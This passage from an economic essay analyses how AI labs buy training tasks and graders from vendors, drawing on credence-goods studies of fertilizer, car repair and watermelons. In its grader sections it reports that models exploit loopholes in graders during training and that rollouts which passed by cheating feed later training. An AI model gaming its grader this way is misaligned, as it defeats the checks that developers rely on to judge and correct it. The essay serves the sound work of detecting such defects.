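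The experiment tested all 16 combinations of four conditions. Liability required sellers to supply a version that met the buyer's need, and verifiability required them to charge the price of the version they supplied. With reputation, buyers could recognize sellers they had dealt with before, and with competition, they could choose among four sellers. The table shows how often sellers supplied the cheap version to buyers who needed the better one, and what share of the possible gains from trade each market achieved.

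| What buyers could do | Undertreatment, neither rule | Undertreatment, verifiability | Gains, neither rule | Gains, verifiability | Gains, liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither recognize nor choose sellers | 53% | 60% | 18% | 16% | 84% |
| Recognize sellers | 56% | 38% | 27% | 30% | 72% |
| Choose among sellers | 73% | 53% | 13% | 34% | 92% |
| Recognize and choose sellers | 64% | 36% | 14% | 46% | 96% |

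Liability had by far the largest effect. In the simplest market, it raised the frequency of trade from 45% to 82%. Buyers paid slightly more on average (7.77 points instead of 7.08) but earned 2.12 points instead of 1.00. Without liability, they would have earned more by staying out of the market and taking the 1.6 points.

The experiment's rules guaranteed part of this result, because a liable seller could not undertreat anyone. The experiment therefore shows the value of a perfect warranty, one that covers every failure and needs no proof. A lab can't get such a warranty for a task, because someone has to find the fault and show that it was in the grader.

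In the simplest market, verifiability had no effect, although theory predicted that it would work as well as liability. Sellers could have removed their own temptation to cheat by charging 4 points more for the version that cost them 4 points more to provide. Only about 4% of posted price pairs did this. The most common pair was 6 and 8, which gave the seller a profit of 4 points on the cheap version and 2 on the better one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, who had earlier passed on the advice to ask a mechanic for the replaced part, were among those who concluded from the experiment that this kind of proof is practically no help.

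Being able to see which version was delivered may help a lab more than it helped the students. A student who saw that they had received the cheap version didn't know whether they needed the better one. A lab knows that it wants a tested grader, so it can refuse a task that comes without convincing evidence of testing. But labs mostly have to guess what careful work costs a vendor, while the students knew sellers' costs exactly. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a model by Hilger in which no set of prices makes every seller fully honest when buyers can't see sellers' costs.

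In the simplest market with neither liability nor verifiability, 27% of sellers were honest anyway, giving every buyer the right version in all 16 rounds. Some task vendors presumably also test their graders because they want to do good work, though a lab can't easily tell which ones.

### Why recognizing sellers did so little

When neither rule applied, buyers were more willing to trust sellers they could recognize, and the frequency of trade rose from 45% to 63%, but sellers undertreated about as often as before. Dulleck and colleagues contrast this with experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, who found large benefits from reputation in a similar game. Every buyer in that game needed high quality, so buyers always discovered cheating. In the 2011 experiment, a seller who always supplied the cheap version disappointed only half of their buyers, so the detection rate was 50%, and those buyers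 knew who was responsible. Many task defects are probably harder to detect than the cheating in that experiment.

But the experiment's conditions made it hard for repeat business to restrain sellers. Everyone knew that round 16 was the last. A buyer who could recognize a bad seller but not choose another could only refuse to trade. Buyers also never learned how a seller had treated others. Labs can choose their vendors, and their contracts have no known final round.

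Competition gave buyers that choice, but it also lowered prices. When neither rule applied and buyers could recognize sellers, the average price paid was 7.14 points without competition and 5.80 with it. An honest seller's average cost was 4 points, so competition reduced the profit on honest work from 3.14 points to 1.80 per sale, and sellers had less to lose from a bad reputation. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that a later experiment by Mimra and colleagues found more fraud when sellers competed on price than when prices were fixed, partly for this reason. A lab that makes vendors compete on price could weaken its threat to leave in the same way.

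Results outside the laboratory are mixed. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite a study of German garages that found less fraud where there were more competitors nearby, and a study of Swiss dentists that found no such effect. They also describe undercover garage visits by the economist Henry Schneider, who told some mechanics that he was new in town and looking for a reliable garage, and others that he was about to leave. The prospect of future business lowered the average diagnosis fee by about 37% but made no detectable difference to the repairs, more than half of which were unnecessary. One explanation is that mechanics competed for a repeat customer through the fee because he could judge it. A task vendor hoping for another contract might similarly offer a discount, faster delivery or a better-looking replica, but spend no more time testing its graders for exploits.

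### Diluted fertilizer and noisy harvests

A garage customer at least knows which garage worked on the car. A lab with a disappointing model may not know what caused the problem, much as a farmer may not know whether a poor harvest came from the fertilizer, seed, soil, weather or the farmer's own mistakes.

Bold, Kaizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Lemon Technologies and Adoption*, studied this problem in Uganda. They sent undercover shoppers to 129 shops to buy 369 samples of urea, a common nitrogen fertilizer, and tested each sample three times. The samples averaged 31.8% nitrogen, almost a third less than the 46% in authentic urea. Price was unrelated to quality. They also bought hybrid maize seed from 30 shops and estimated from its yields that about half was authentic, though with 30 samples this estimate is rough.

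They then grew maize on 450 plots at five research stations, using urea they had diluted with sand. With ordinary seed, each percentage point of nitrogen added 49 kilograms of maize per hectare. At that rate, the average nitrogen shortfall in urea from the shops would reduce a farmer's yield by about 0.7 tonnes per hectare. But yields also varied for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 0.77 tonnes, so one poor harvest is weak evidence of bad fertilizer.

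Bold and colleagues used these figures to work out how fast a farmer could learn about a fertilizer's quality. They assumed that he started with no idea of the quality, tried the same fertilizer repeatedly on a small plot, and drew the correct statistical conclusion each time. They defined strong evidence as odds of 10 to 1 that the fertilizer wasn't worth buying. The farmer would reach those odds after one harvest if more than 55% of the nitrogen was missing, and after five if more than 37% was. With the average shortfall of 31%, he would need more than ten harvests.

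The samples fit this pattern. Only 4% had lost more than half their nitrogen, and about 60% were in the range where learning is slow. In the model, sellers of moderately diluted fertilizer keep some customers for a long time, because a few farmers have lucky harvests and think the product is good. After 20 harvests, roughly half of the farmers willing to pay the market price were still buying fertilizer that wasn't worth the price.

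Buyers would also be slow to recognize an honest seller. Bold and colleagues simulated what would happen if a shop began selling nearly authentic urea to the farmers they had surveyed. After five harvests, only 16% of the farmers would have strong evidence that it was worth buying. About 70% would by then pay more than the market price, but the average extra amount would be about half what it would be if they knew the quality for certain. The shop could win many customers or charge a higher price, but it would struggle to do both. It would also have to pay for authentic urea while the farmers were learning.

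If tasks are similar, labs will stop buying from vendors whose software crashes or whose tasks are mostly impossible, while moderately careless vendors will stay in business. A lab that judged vendors only by its finished models would have a harder time noticing defects than the farmer, because the average shortfall in the fertilizer lowered yield by about 0.9 standard deviations, while the faulty batch in the earlier retraining example lowered the model's score by half a standard deviation.

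But a lab can check a task without waiting to see how training turns out. It can open the grader, attack it for a few cents and read the model's attempts, whereas the Ugandan farmers had no practical way to test a bag of fertilizer for nitrogen. This is probably the best reason to expect labs to learn faster than farmers. The advantage is smaller for loopholes that only a future model will find, because no test at delivery measures them as directly as a chemist can measure nitrogen.

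### When good sellers take the blame

Noise protects careless sellers, but it can also hurt other sellers. The students in the 2011 experiment bought in 57% of rounds after getting a sufficient version, but in only 32% after being undertreated. These figures come from markets where students couldn't recognize sellers, so the seller who lost the next sale was often not the one who had undertreated them.

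Fertilizer sellers in Tanzania seem to have faced unfair distrust on a larger scale. Michelson, Fairbairn and colleagues (2021), in *Misperceived quality*, tested fertilizer from sellers in an important farming region and found that it met industry standards. Farmers nevertheless believed that sellers were adulterating it, so they were willing to pay less for it than for fertilizer of verified quality.

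*Misattribution prevents learning* (Hoel, Michelson and colleagues, 2024) explains how such beliefs can survive years of use. Good fertilizer sometimes gives a poor harvest because of bad luck or bad management, and a farmer who blames the fertilizer becomes more certain, wrongly, that it is bad. In their model, this misattribution slows or prevents learning. They conclude that products like fertilizer are credence goods, even though farmers use them and see the harvest. Bold and colleagues had called fertilizer an experience good, and their ideal farmer eventually learns the truth because he allows correctly for luck. Similarly, whether a lab can eventually detect a task's hidden defects may depend on how honestly it considers its own mistakes.

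These accounts conflict on how bad the fertilizer was. Hoel and colleagues write that multiple studies have found nearly all fertilizer in the area to be good, which is hard to reconcile with a 31% shortfall in Uganda. The two countries' markets may differ, but the Ugandan figure shouldn't be taken as typical of East Africa. The estimates of learning speed depend less on this dispute, because they come from plots where the researchers knew how much they had diluted the urea.

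In the single-sale example, mistaken blame raised the penalty needed to deter carelessness. It also raises the premium needed in repeat business. Suppose a careful vendor has a chance f of losing its contract each quarter because the lab wrongly blames it, and a careless vendor has a chance d of losing it for any reason related to quality. Care improves the chance of keeping the contract by only d − f. The contract is also worth less, because even a careful vendor may lose it. With the discount rate r and the costs cH and cL from the earlier formula, the smallest premium that keeps the vendor careful becomes

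premium = (r + f)/(d − f) × (cH − cL)

With r at 5%, d at 25% and a saving of $600 from careless work, the premium is $120 if the lab never blames a careful vendor. It rises to $300 if f is 5%, and to $600 if f is 10%. The lab in the earlier example could pay at most $500, so it could not pay enough to sustain careful work if f were 10%, even though a careless vendor would be two and a half times as likely as a careful one to lose its contract.

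A lab might try to solve the problem by dropping vendors more readily after a bad result. This raises d, but it usually raises f too. If d rises from 25% to 50% and f from 5% to 30%, the premium rises from $300 to $1,050. Investigating bad results more accurately works better here than dropping vendors more readily.

A trial in Tanzania suggests that outside evidence can reduce this kind of distrust. In *Restoring Trust*, Michelson, Magomba and Maertens (2024) told farmers and sellers in randomly chosen groups of markets that tests had found the local urea to be good. In an earlier version of the paper, Michelson and her co-authors report that 80% of farmers had believed it was bad. The information improved farmers' beliefs and increased their purchases. Retailers reported higher sales at stable prices, so they gained by selling more rather than by charging more.

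An independent audit of graders could help careful task vendors in the same way. But the trial took place where the fertilizer was already good, so it doesn't show that publishing test results would make careless sellers improve. Grader audits would also be harder to publish than fertilizer tests, because labs keep their training priorities secret and a vendor may not want competitors to see how its graders work.

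### A label for sweet watermelons

*Melons as Lemons* (Bai, 2024) tested what leads sellers to improve quality. Sweet and bland watermelons look nearly the same, and stalls in Shijiazhuang, China, sold them in one pile at one price. Yet shoppers said they would pay 28% more on average for a better pile. Bai asked 30 sellers and 150 shoppers to pick the sweeter melons from samples of 10 or fewer. The sellers did fairly well, but the shoppers did no better than chance.

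No watermelon seller had a reputation for sweetness, even though repeat business should have given sellers a reason to build one. Unlike with fertilizer, shoppers learn a watermelon's quality when they eat it. They also know who sold it, and shopper and seller usually return to the same market.

Quality varied widely from melon to melon, which was one difficulty for buyers. In a sample of 300, 27% were sweet, 30% were plain, and 70% of the variation was between melons at the same stall. Suppose that half of a careful seller's melons are sweet, compared with 27% of other sellers' melons. A shopper who thinks there is a 10% chance that a seller is careful should raise this to only 17% after one sweet melon, and would need four in a row to go above 50%. A shopper who started at 50% would be at 65% after one. Pessimistic buyers are therefore slow to reward an improvement, and a seller who expects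 this has little reason to make one.

Bai's experiment covered 60 sellers in 60 markets during eight weeks of the peak season. In 40 randomly chosen markets, the seller could label premium melons with either cheap stickers or a laser-cut mark, which shoppers regarded as a credible sign of quality because it was more expensive. Bai also temporarily paid some sellers to provide sweeter melons. Field workers measured sweetness, prices and sales, and 675 households kept diaries of the fruit they bought and ate.

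Sellers with the laser mark offered sweeter melons, charged more and sold more, and their profits rose by 30–40%. Sellers with stickers did no better than those with no label. The temporary payments also raised quality, but the improvement outlasted the payments only among sellers with the laser mark. Bai's estimates from the diaries suggest that shoppers began with lower expectations of melons with stickers, so a seller using stickers would have needed a long time to earn a reputation.

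The improvement ended with the experiment. In the next season, nobody provided the laser marks and every market went back to undifferentiated piles. Bai suggests that small sellers may have too little incentive to buy the technology themselves, but a larger firm further up the supply chain could profitably do so.

A task vendor would need a signal that costs a careless firm more than a careful one. For example, it could promise to pay the lab $1,000 for every fault the lab confirms in a grader. With the fault and recognition rates from the earlier sampling example, the promise costs the careful vendor an average of $15 per task (5% × 30% × $1,000) and the careless one $180 (60% × 30% × $1,000). If the promise persuades the lab to pay $100 more per task, only the careful vendor gains by making it.

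A promise of this size would help a lab tell the two vendors apart, but it wouldn't make a vendor careful if carelessness saves it $600 per task. The vendor would have to owe about $3,640 per confirmed fault for that. The watermelon label had an advantage over any warranty on tasks, because shoppers could taste every melon and stop buying if the label proved unreliable.

### How AI labs differ from farmers and shoppers

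Labs buy in much larger quantities than households. A lab can sample as many tasks in one afternoon as a household might sample melons in many weeks, so it can judge a vendor's average quality much sooner. In Bold and colleagues' simulation, 16% of farmers had strong evidence after five rounds, and halving the noise in harvests raised that share to about half. A lab can reduce noise by far more than half by checking more tasks, as long as its checks can recognize the defect.

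Each lab also matters more to a vendor than one farmer does to a shop. This supports the optimistic view, because a lab's contract is worth protecting and the revenue from it could pay for audits or guarantees that a fruit stall couldn't afford.

But mistaken blame is more dangerous to a seller with few buyers. The farmers in Bold and colleagues' study disagreed widely about the fertilizer in their nearest shop, though on average they thought 38% of the nitrogen was missing, not far from the 31% that tests found. A shop with hundreds of customers can survive some of them being wrong, but a vendor that sells mainly to one lab may lose most of its business if that lab wrongly blames it. Even a large number of buyers can share the same error, as the farmers in Tanzania did.

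Expertise probably helps labs, though it helps most against sellers who exaggerate what the buyer needs. Dulleck and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which ordinary people were a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations. A lab's researchers should also be hard to oversell, but they can know what they need without knowing whether the vendor tested a particular grader.

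The people who choose tasks at a lab are also spending their employer's money. In a field experiment in Athens that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe, taxi drivers overcharged 37% of passengers who mentioned that their employer would pay, compared with 20% of other passengers. A researcher who is short of tasks and has a generous budget may not look closely at what a seller charges for expert review.

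Labs also don't buy the same product for long. Urea is the same chemical every season, so what a farmer learns from the first nine harvests still applies at the tenth. When Bold and colleagues let the fertilizer's quality change with every purchase, the share of farmers willing to pay the market price after five rounds fell from 12.5% to 6.4%, because past experience was less useful for judging the next bag. A lab that signs one contract a quarter would need two and a half years to complete ten, and by then it would be training a different model, probably on different tasks.

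## What prices and purchases in this market show

Prices and a leading lab's purchases are quick clues to the quality of tasks, but both are easy to misread. A lab that can't spend two years getting to know a vendor might assume that expensive tasks are better, or buy what a leading lab has already bought.

### What tasks cost

Nearly all the public prices date from early 2026. Barber and Denain collected most of them in their interviews, and the price of an ordinary website replica comes from SemiAnalysis.

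| What the lab buys | Reported price |
|---|---|
| A task | $200 to $2,000 |
| An especially complex software engineering task | Up to $20,000, but rarely |
| A replica of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| A replica of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A contract for one quarter | $300,000 to $500,000 (a buyer), often $1 million or more (a seller) |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

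These figures are rough. Only one interviewee mentioned the $300,000 replica, and a contract for $300,000 to $500,000 could buy between 150 and 2,500 tasks. *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, in The Information, gives a similar range for contracts, from hundreds of thousands of dollars to millions.

The early 2026 prices are mostly below the few thousand dollars per task that Erdil and colleagues had forecast for about August 2026. No price per task from the second half of 2026 appears to be public, so the forecast remains unconfirmed. The closest public figure is a task count from September, when Mercor announced, according to EconoTimes, that specialists had prepared 1,928 tasks to train a large Qwen model. Those tasks would cost between $386,000 and $3.9 million at the early 2026 prices, and $5.8 million at $3,000 each, a price in line with the forecast. The forecast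 could also be right for exclusive sales and wrong for others, because a task that costs $1,000 without exclusivity would cost $4,000 or $5,000 with it.

Erdil and colleagues also expected labs to choose quality over quantity. The blogger seanzcai, in *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, writes that by January 2026 many top labs had shifted toward buying raw data, such as detailed records of professionals at work, because newer vendors kept delivering poor environments. If so, labs did care about quality, but some responded by buying raw data instead of paying more for better environments. The blogger offers to appraise vendors' data, so he benefits if people think most of it is bad.

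### Why an expensive task may not have a better grader

No public data connects the price of tasks to their defects, and a task can be expensive for many reasons besides careful testing.

One is expert labor. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, says that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. Its gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. On a $1,200 task, that would leave roughly $400 for everything else. The $400 of testing in the earlier examples would use up that whole margin, unless the contractors' share already includes it. These averages cover all of Mercor's work, much of which isn't tasks. Mercor expects a margin of 46% next year. The increase could include a quality premium, but it could equally come from selling the same product to more customers.

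The raw material for tasks can also be expensive. ChinaTalk reports that vendors spend huge amounts on companies' private code repositories, and SemiAnalysis believes that some buyers acquire failed startups just for their code. A task built from unusual code may well teach a model more, but its tests can still accept a wrong fix.

Exclusivity alone can account for much of the price range. A task that sells for $400 without exclusive rights could sell for $2,000 with them, even though the grader is the same. The multiple of four to five is about what a vendor would need if it otherwise expected to sell the task to four or five labs and copies cost it nothing.

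Low prices are also an ambiguous sign of quality. SemiAnalysis thinks that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, probably to drive down costs through competition, and that investors attracted to the market help pay those costs. A careful vendor with generous investors might therefore charge less than a careless one without them.

The same data is also worth different amounts to different buyers. In *Selling Training Data*, Huang, Zhao and Zhong (2024) model a seller whose customers already have some data. In one example, a customer's model classifies 70% of cases correctly, so a dataset that corrected every error would add 30 percentage points. For a model already 90% accurate, the same dataset would add only 10. Huang and colleagues find that the seller often does best by offering one complete dataset at one price, because customers can adjust how they use their own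 data to exploit cheaper, tailored versions. They assume the customer knows exactly what the dataset contains, so their analysis doesn't cover hidden defects.

Difficulty is the most troublesome reason for a high price, because a grader that rejects correct solutions makes a task look harder. If the grader rejects half of the correct solutions, a task that the model solves 40% of the time appears to have a pass rate of 20%. As seanzcai points out, anyone can write a test that models fail. A task that the model never passes in 200 attempts is a benchmark at best, but one that it sometimes solves within 30 attempts can be used for training.

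Choosing tasks because models fail them also concentrates the faulty ones. Scale AI's *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data* describes its tasks as "curated to the cases where state-of-the-art models still fail." Suppose 5% of a vendor's tasks are impossible and models fail 30% of the rest. Among the tasks that models fail, the share of impossible ones is

0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.30) = 15%

OpenAI's audit of the hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified suggests that hidden defects do occur. A vendor can remove many of them with blind solves, and Scale AI may do so.

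The blogger seanzcai says vendors can present poor data as good because few outsiders audit it and some researchers who buy it aren't experts in the field it covers. He also accuses large data companies of making their own benchmarks harder once models do well on them, to make customers think they need more data, but he gives no examples.

How labs organize their buying may make this worse. The Information reports that at some labs teams or researchers make their own deals with vendors, while OpenAI has a central data team. If one team at a lab drops a vendor and another team there hires it the next month, the vendor loses much less from careless work than it does in the earlier formulas.

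### Buying what a leading lab has bought

A lab can rely on another lab's judgment of a product instead of evaluating it independently. In November 2026, ChinaTalk reported that Chinese labs buy exactly the same products as OpenAI and Anthropic because they know they are good. ChinaTalk gives no specific example, and its evidence of Mercor's sale to Alibaba doesn't show that an American lab had bought the same environments. The practice is plausible, though. Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, a Bosnian article about a Forbes investigation, describes ready-made datasets that vendors sell to many customers, and says that Chinese labs can skip months of development and testing by buying them.

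The savings could be large. Erdil and colleagues estimated that one training run uses $480 of computing per task. At that rate, a lab that tries out 400 tasks spends $192,000 before it knows which ones are any good. ChinaTalk cites a study in which rollouts took up more than 70% of the time spent on this kind of training. It adds that rollouts need a lot of fast memory, which Chinese chips lack, so avoiding wasted rollouts is especially valuable to Chinese labs.

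How much the second lab can learn depends on what the first lab was able to detect. Suppose half of all products are sound and the other half crash under heavy use. A leading lab tests them and buys 80% of the sound ones and 10% of those that crash. If another lab sees that the leading lab bought a product, it can raise its estimate that the product is sound from 50% to

0.80/(0.80 + 0.10) = 89%

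Now suppose the faulty half contain exploitable errors instead, and the leading lab's tests catch only 5% of them. It buys 80% of the sound products and 76% of the faulty ones. Its purchase now raises the other lab's estimate only to

0.80/(0.80 + 0.76) = 51%

OpenAI's purchase of a product is strong evidence that the software runs but almost no evidence that the grader is hard to exploit. A Chinese lab that buys the product because OpenAI did will avoid the faults OpenAI looked for but still get any that it missed.

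A first order is weaker evidence of quality than a repeat order. The first lab to buy a product usually orders before training on it, having seen only samples and perhaps a short trial. If it orders again after a full training run, it was at least not badly disappointed. Outsiders often can't tell whether an order they hear about is a first or a repeat. SemiAnalysis reports that labs buy website replicas once and reuse them for later models, so there may be no repeat orders for those.

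A product can also suit the first lab but not the second. ChinaTalk notes that an environment is valuable only if its difficulty suits a particular model. Tasks that a leading model passes 30% of the time may be impossible for a weaker one. Egashira and colleagues found that the same grading flaw ruined one model's training but did not harm another's. The first lab may also have used the tasks only for supervised fine-tuning, and so had little need for a good grader.

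When labs copy the first buyer, their purchases add no new evidence about the product's quality. In the earlier example, four labs that checked independently had a 68% chance between them of catching careless work. If three of them skip their checks because the first lab bought the product, the chance falls to that lab's 25%. A fifth lab that sees four satisfied customers would be wrong to treat them as four separate tests.

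Vendors advertise their best customers. ChinaTalk found that Surge's website offers "RL environments built by the same experts behind our frontier-lab work." This describes the people who built the environments and doesn't mean that a leading lab has tested them. Some vendors told Forbes that they don't disclose their clients, so customers may also have trouble checking such claims. The founders' careers can be a similar clue. According to seanzcai, some of the companies that easily won contracts right away were run by former AI researchers. These founders probably know how to build a good grader, but their background doesn't show how much time they spent on a particular batch.

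### What exclusive sales change

A lab that buys exclusive rights prevents competitors from copying its purchase. But it is also the only customer that can find faults in the product, so it can't learn about them from other labs.

Vendors still carry some knowledge from one customer to the next. ChinaTalk points out that a vendor that can't resell a PowerPoint clone can still avoid the same mistakes when it builds a similar one for someone else. If Anthropic complains about a grader, the vendor's next customer may get a better grader without hearing about the complaint. This helps only with faults that the first customer found and reported.

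Whether exclusivity makes a vendor more careful depends on how its other customers would have behaved. Suppose a vendor has future profit worth $2,500 per task at stake, either with one exclusive customer or split equally among five. Each lab that checks has a 25% chance of finding a fault and tracing it to the vendor. Careless work then has these expected costs for the vendor:

| Customers | Expected loss from careless work |
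|---|---|
| One exclusive customer, which checks | $625 |
| Five customers that all check but don't talk to each other | $625 |
| Five customers that all check, and all leave if one finds a fault | $1,907 |
| Five customers, of which only the first checks, that don't talk to each other | $125 |

If careless work saves the vendor $600, an exclusive contract is just enough to deter it. Selling to five labs deters carelessness much more strongly if the labs check independently and share what they find, but hardly at all if they rely on the first lab's checks and share nothing.

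Selling a task to several labs also lets the vendor spread the cost of testing it. If five labs buy the task, a $400 test adds $80 to the cost of each copy. A ready-made task could therefore be better tested than an exclusive one at a fraction of the price, provided customers reward the vendor for testing it.

### How a short selling life affects care

A task loses value as models improve. A lab that drops tasks once its model passes them 70% of the time has little reason to buy one the model already passes that often. Tasks also lose value because, according to ChinaTalk, a lab can eventually have a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra produce good slides to imitate, or even build practice environments, instead of buying them from a vendor.

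ChinaTalk argues that vendors have an incentive to sell a product to as many customers as possible before it loses its value, since extra copies cost almost nothing. Testing delays those sales, and the lost revenue adds to its cost. Suppose a vendor can sell a task to five labs at $500 each, or $2,500 in total, but the price falls by 40% per quarter. A month of extra testing loses the vendor about $390 in revenue, so a test that costs $400 in wages and computing costs about $790 in total.

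Fast sales also leave customers less time to learn from one another. If a vendor sells most copies of a task in one quarter and a loophole takes two quarters to appear, nearly every customer has paid before the first complaint. The complaint can still hurt sales of the vendor's next product, so the prospect of repeat business can give vendors a reason to avoid defects even when no single task sells for long. Labs that constantly need harder tasks decide each quarter whether to buy from the same vendor again.

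This works only if the vendor expects to stay in business long enough to sell another product. In January 2026, SemiAnalysis described almost all environment companies as very young, with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. The Information reported that startups in the wider data business seem to lack any lasting advantage over competitors, and that their boom may soon end. A founder who agrees has a reason to sell quickly and worry less about later complaints.

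Vendors vary in how much they depend on wide sales. According to ChinaTalk, AfterQuery reportedly gets half of its $100 million in annualized revenue from Chinese customers. Kulikova's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* reports that Forbes put the Chinese share of Mercor's revenue at 2% in the second quarter of 2026, while Mercor's chief executive said it was under 1%. Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor wants more of this business and plans to open an office in Asia. Vendors can also lose goodwill by selling widely. Kulikova describes public criticism of Mercor's Chinese sales by the founders of Micro1 and Scale AI, both competitors, and American labs may also object to vendors helping their Chinese rivals.

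Some parts of a product keep their value longer than others. A Slack replica can support harder tasks next year even if models have mastered this year's. A vendor that hopes to keep selling the replica therefore has more reason to fix bugs in it than in a grader that will soon be obsolete.

The short life of a task limits some of the damage from a bad grader, because a lab may drop the task before its model learns to exploit the grader. But SemiAnalysis reports that labs keep records of old rollouts and feed them into other stages of training. If those records include attempts that passed by cheating, a later model could learn from them even after the lab drops the task.

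### What contracts could cover

No lab or vendor appears to have published a contract for tasks, so it is unclear how common payment on acceptance, free rework or trial batches are. The clearest public information comes from Innodata, a listed company that sells training data more generally. Innodata warned investors in its February 2026 annual report, excerpted by Boardroom Alpha, that customers may terminate contracts, that committed volumes of work may not materialize, and that customers can end most contracts for project work without giving a reason. It gave the same warning in an earlier filing with the US securities regulator, the SEC. SemiAnalysis believes that Anthropic requires its vendors to use particular software frameworks in most fields, which should reduce crashes and installation problems but doesn't make graders harder to exploit.

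In principle, these terms could protect a lab against different faults:

| Contract term | What it could cover | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Payment on acceptance | Crashes, impossible tasks and other faults that the lab finds on delivery | Loopholes that appear only during training |
| Free rework | Any fault that the lab can demonstrate | Faults that nobody finds, and computing already wasted |
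| Trial batch | Vendors that can't do the work | Vendors that are careful only during the trial |
| Withholding part of the price until after training | Faults that appear late and that the lab can trace | Faults that the lab blames on its own training recipe |
| Cancellation at will | Any disappointment, proven or not | Faults that the lab never notices |

Free rework is a weak deterrent against skipping tests. In the single-sale example, a vendor that skipped $400 of testing had a 15% chance of being caught. If a caught vendor only has to do the testing it skipped, its expected cost is $60. Even if it has to rebuild the whole task for $1,000, the expected cost is $150, which is less than the $400 it saved. Free rework is still useful for honest mistakes, because the lab gets a working task and the vendor learns what went wrong.

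A trial batch mainly shows how well a vendor can make tasks, and the vendor may take less care once it has won the larger order. Suppose a vendor carefully tests a trial batch of 20 tasks to win an order for 400. The extra testing costs it $8,000, and it can then save $160,000 by testing none of the 400. A lab can reduce this problem by checking a random sample of every delivery.

Withholding payment helps with faults that appear late, but the lab can withhold no more than the price. Even if it withholds the full price until training ends, the careless vendor risks no more than it did with a refund in the single-sale example, and that was too little to deter it. Huang and colleagues assume that a contract can't depend on results and that the customer pays before seeing any. A lab may be in much the same position when it can't prove why its model turned out badly.

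A customer who can cancel at will can threaten all of a vendor's future sales without proving a fault, so cancellation can be a much larger penalty than a refund. But customers can also cancel for reasons unrelated to the tasks. The Chinese summary reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security incident in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July. The risk of losing orders for unrelated reasons greatly raises the premium needed to keep a vendor careful. A lab could lower that premium by guaranteeing several quarters of orders unless it finds a fault in the vendor's work. The guarantee would have to specify what counts as proof, and a vendor whose faults are hard to prove would be safer from cancellation than before.
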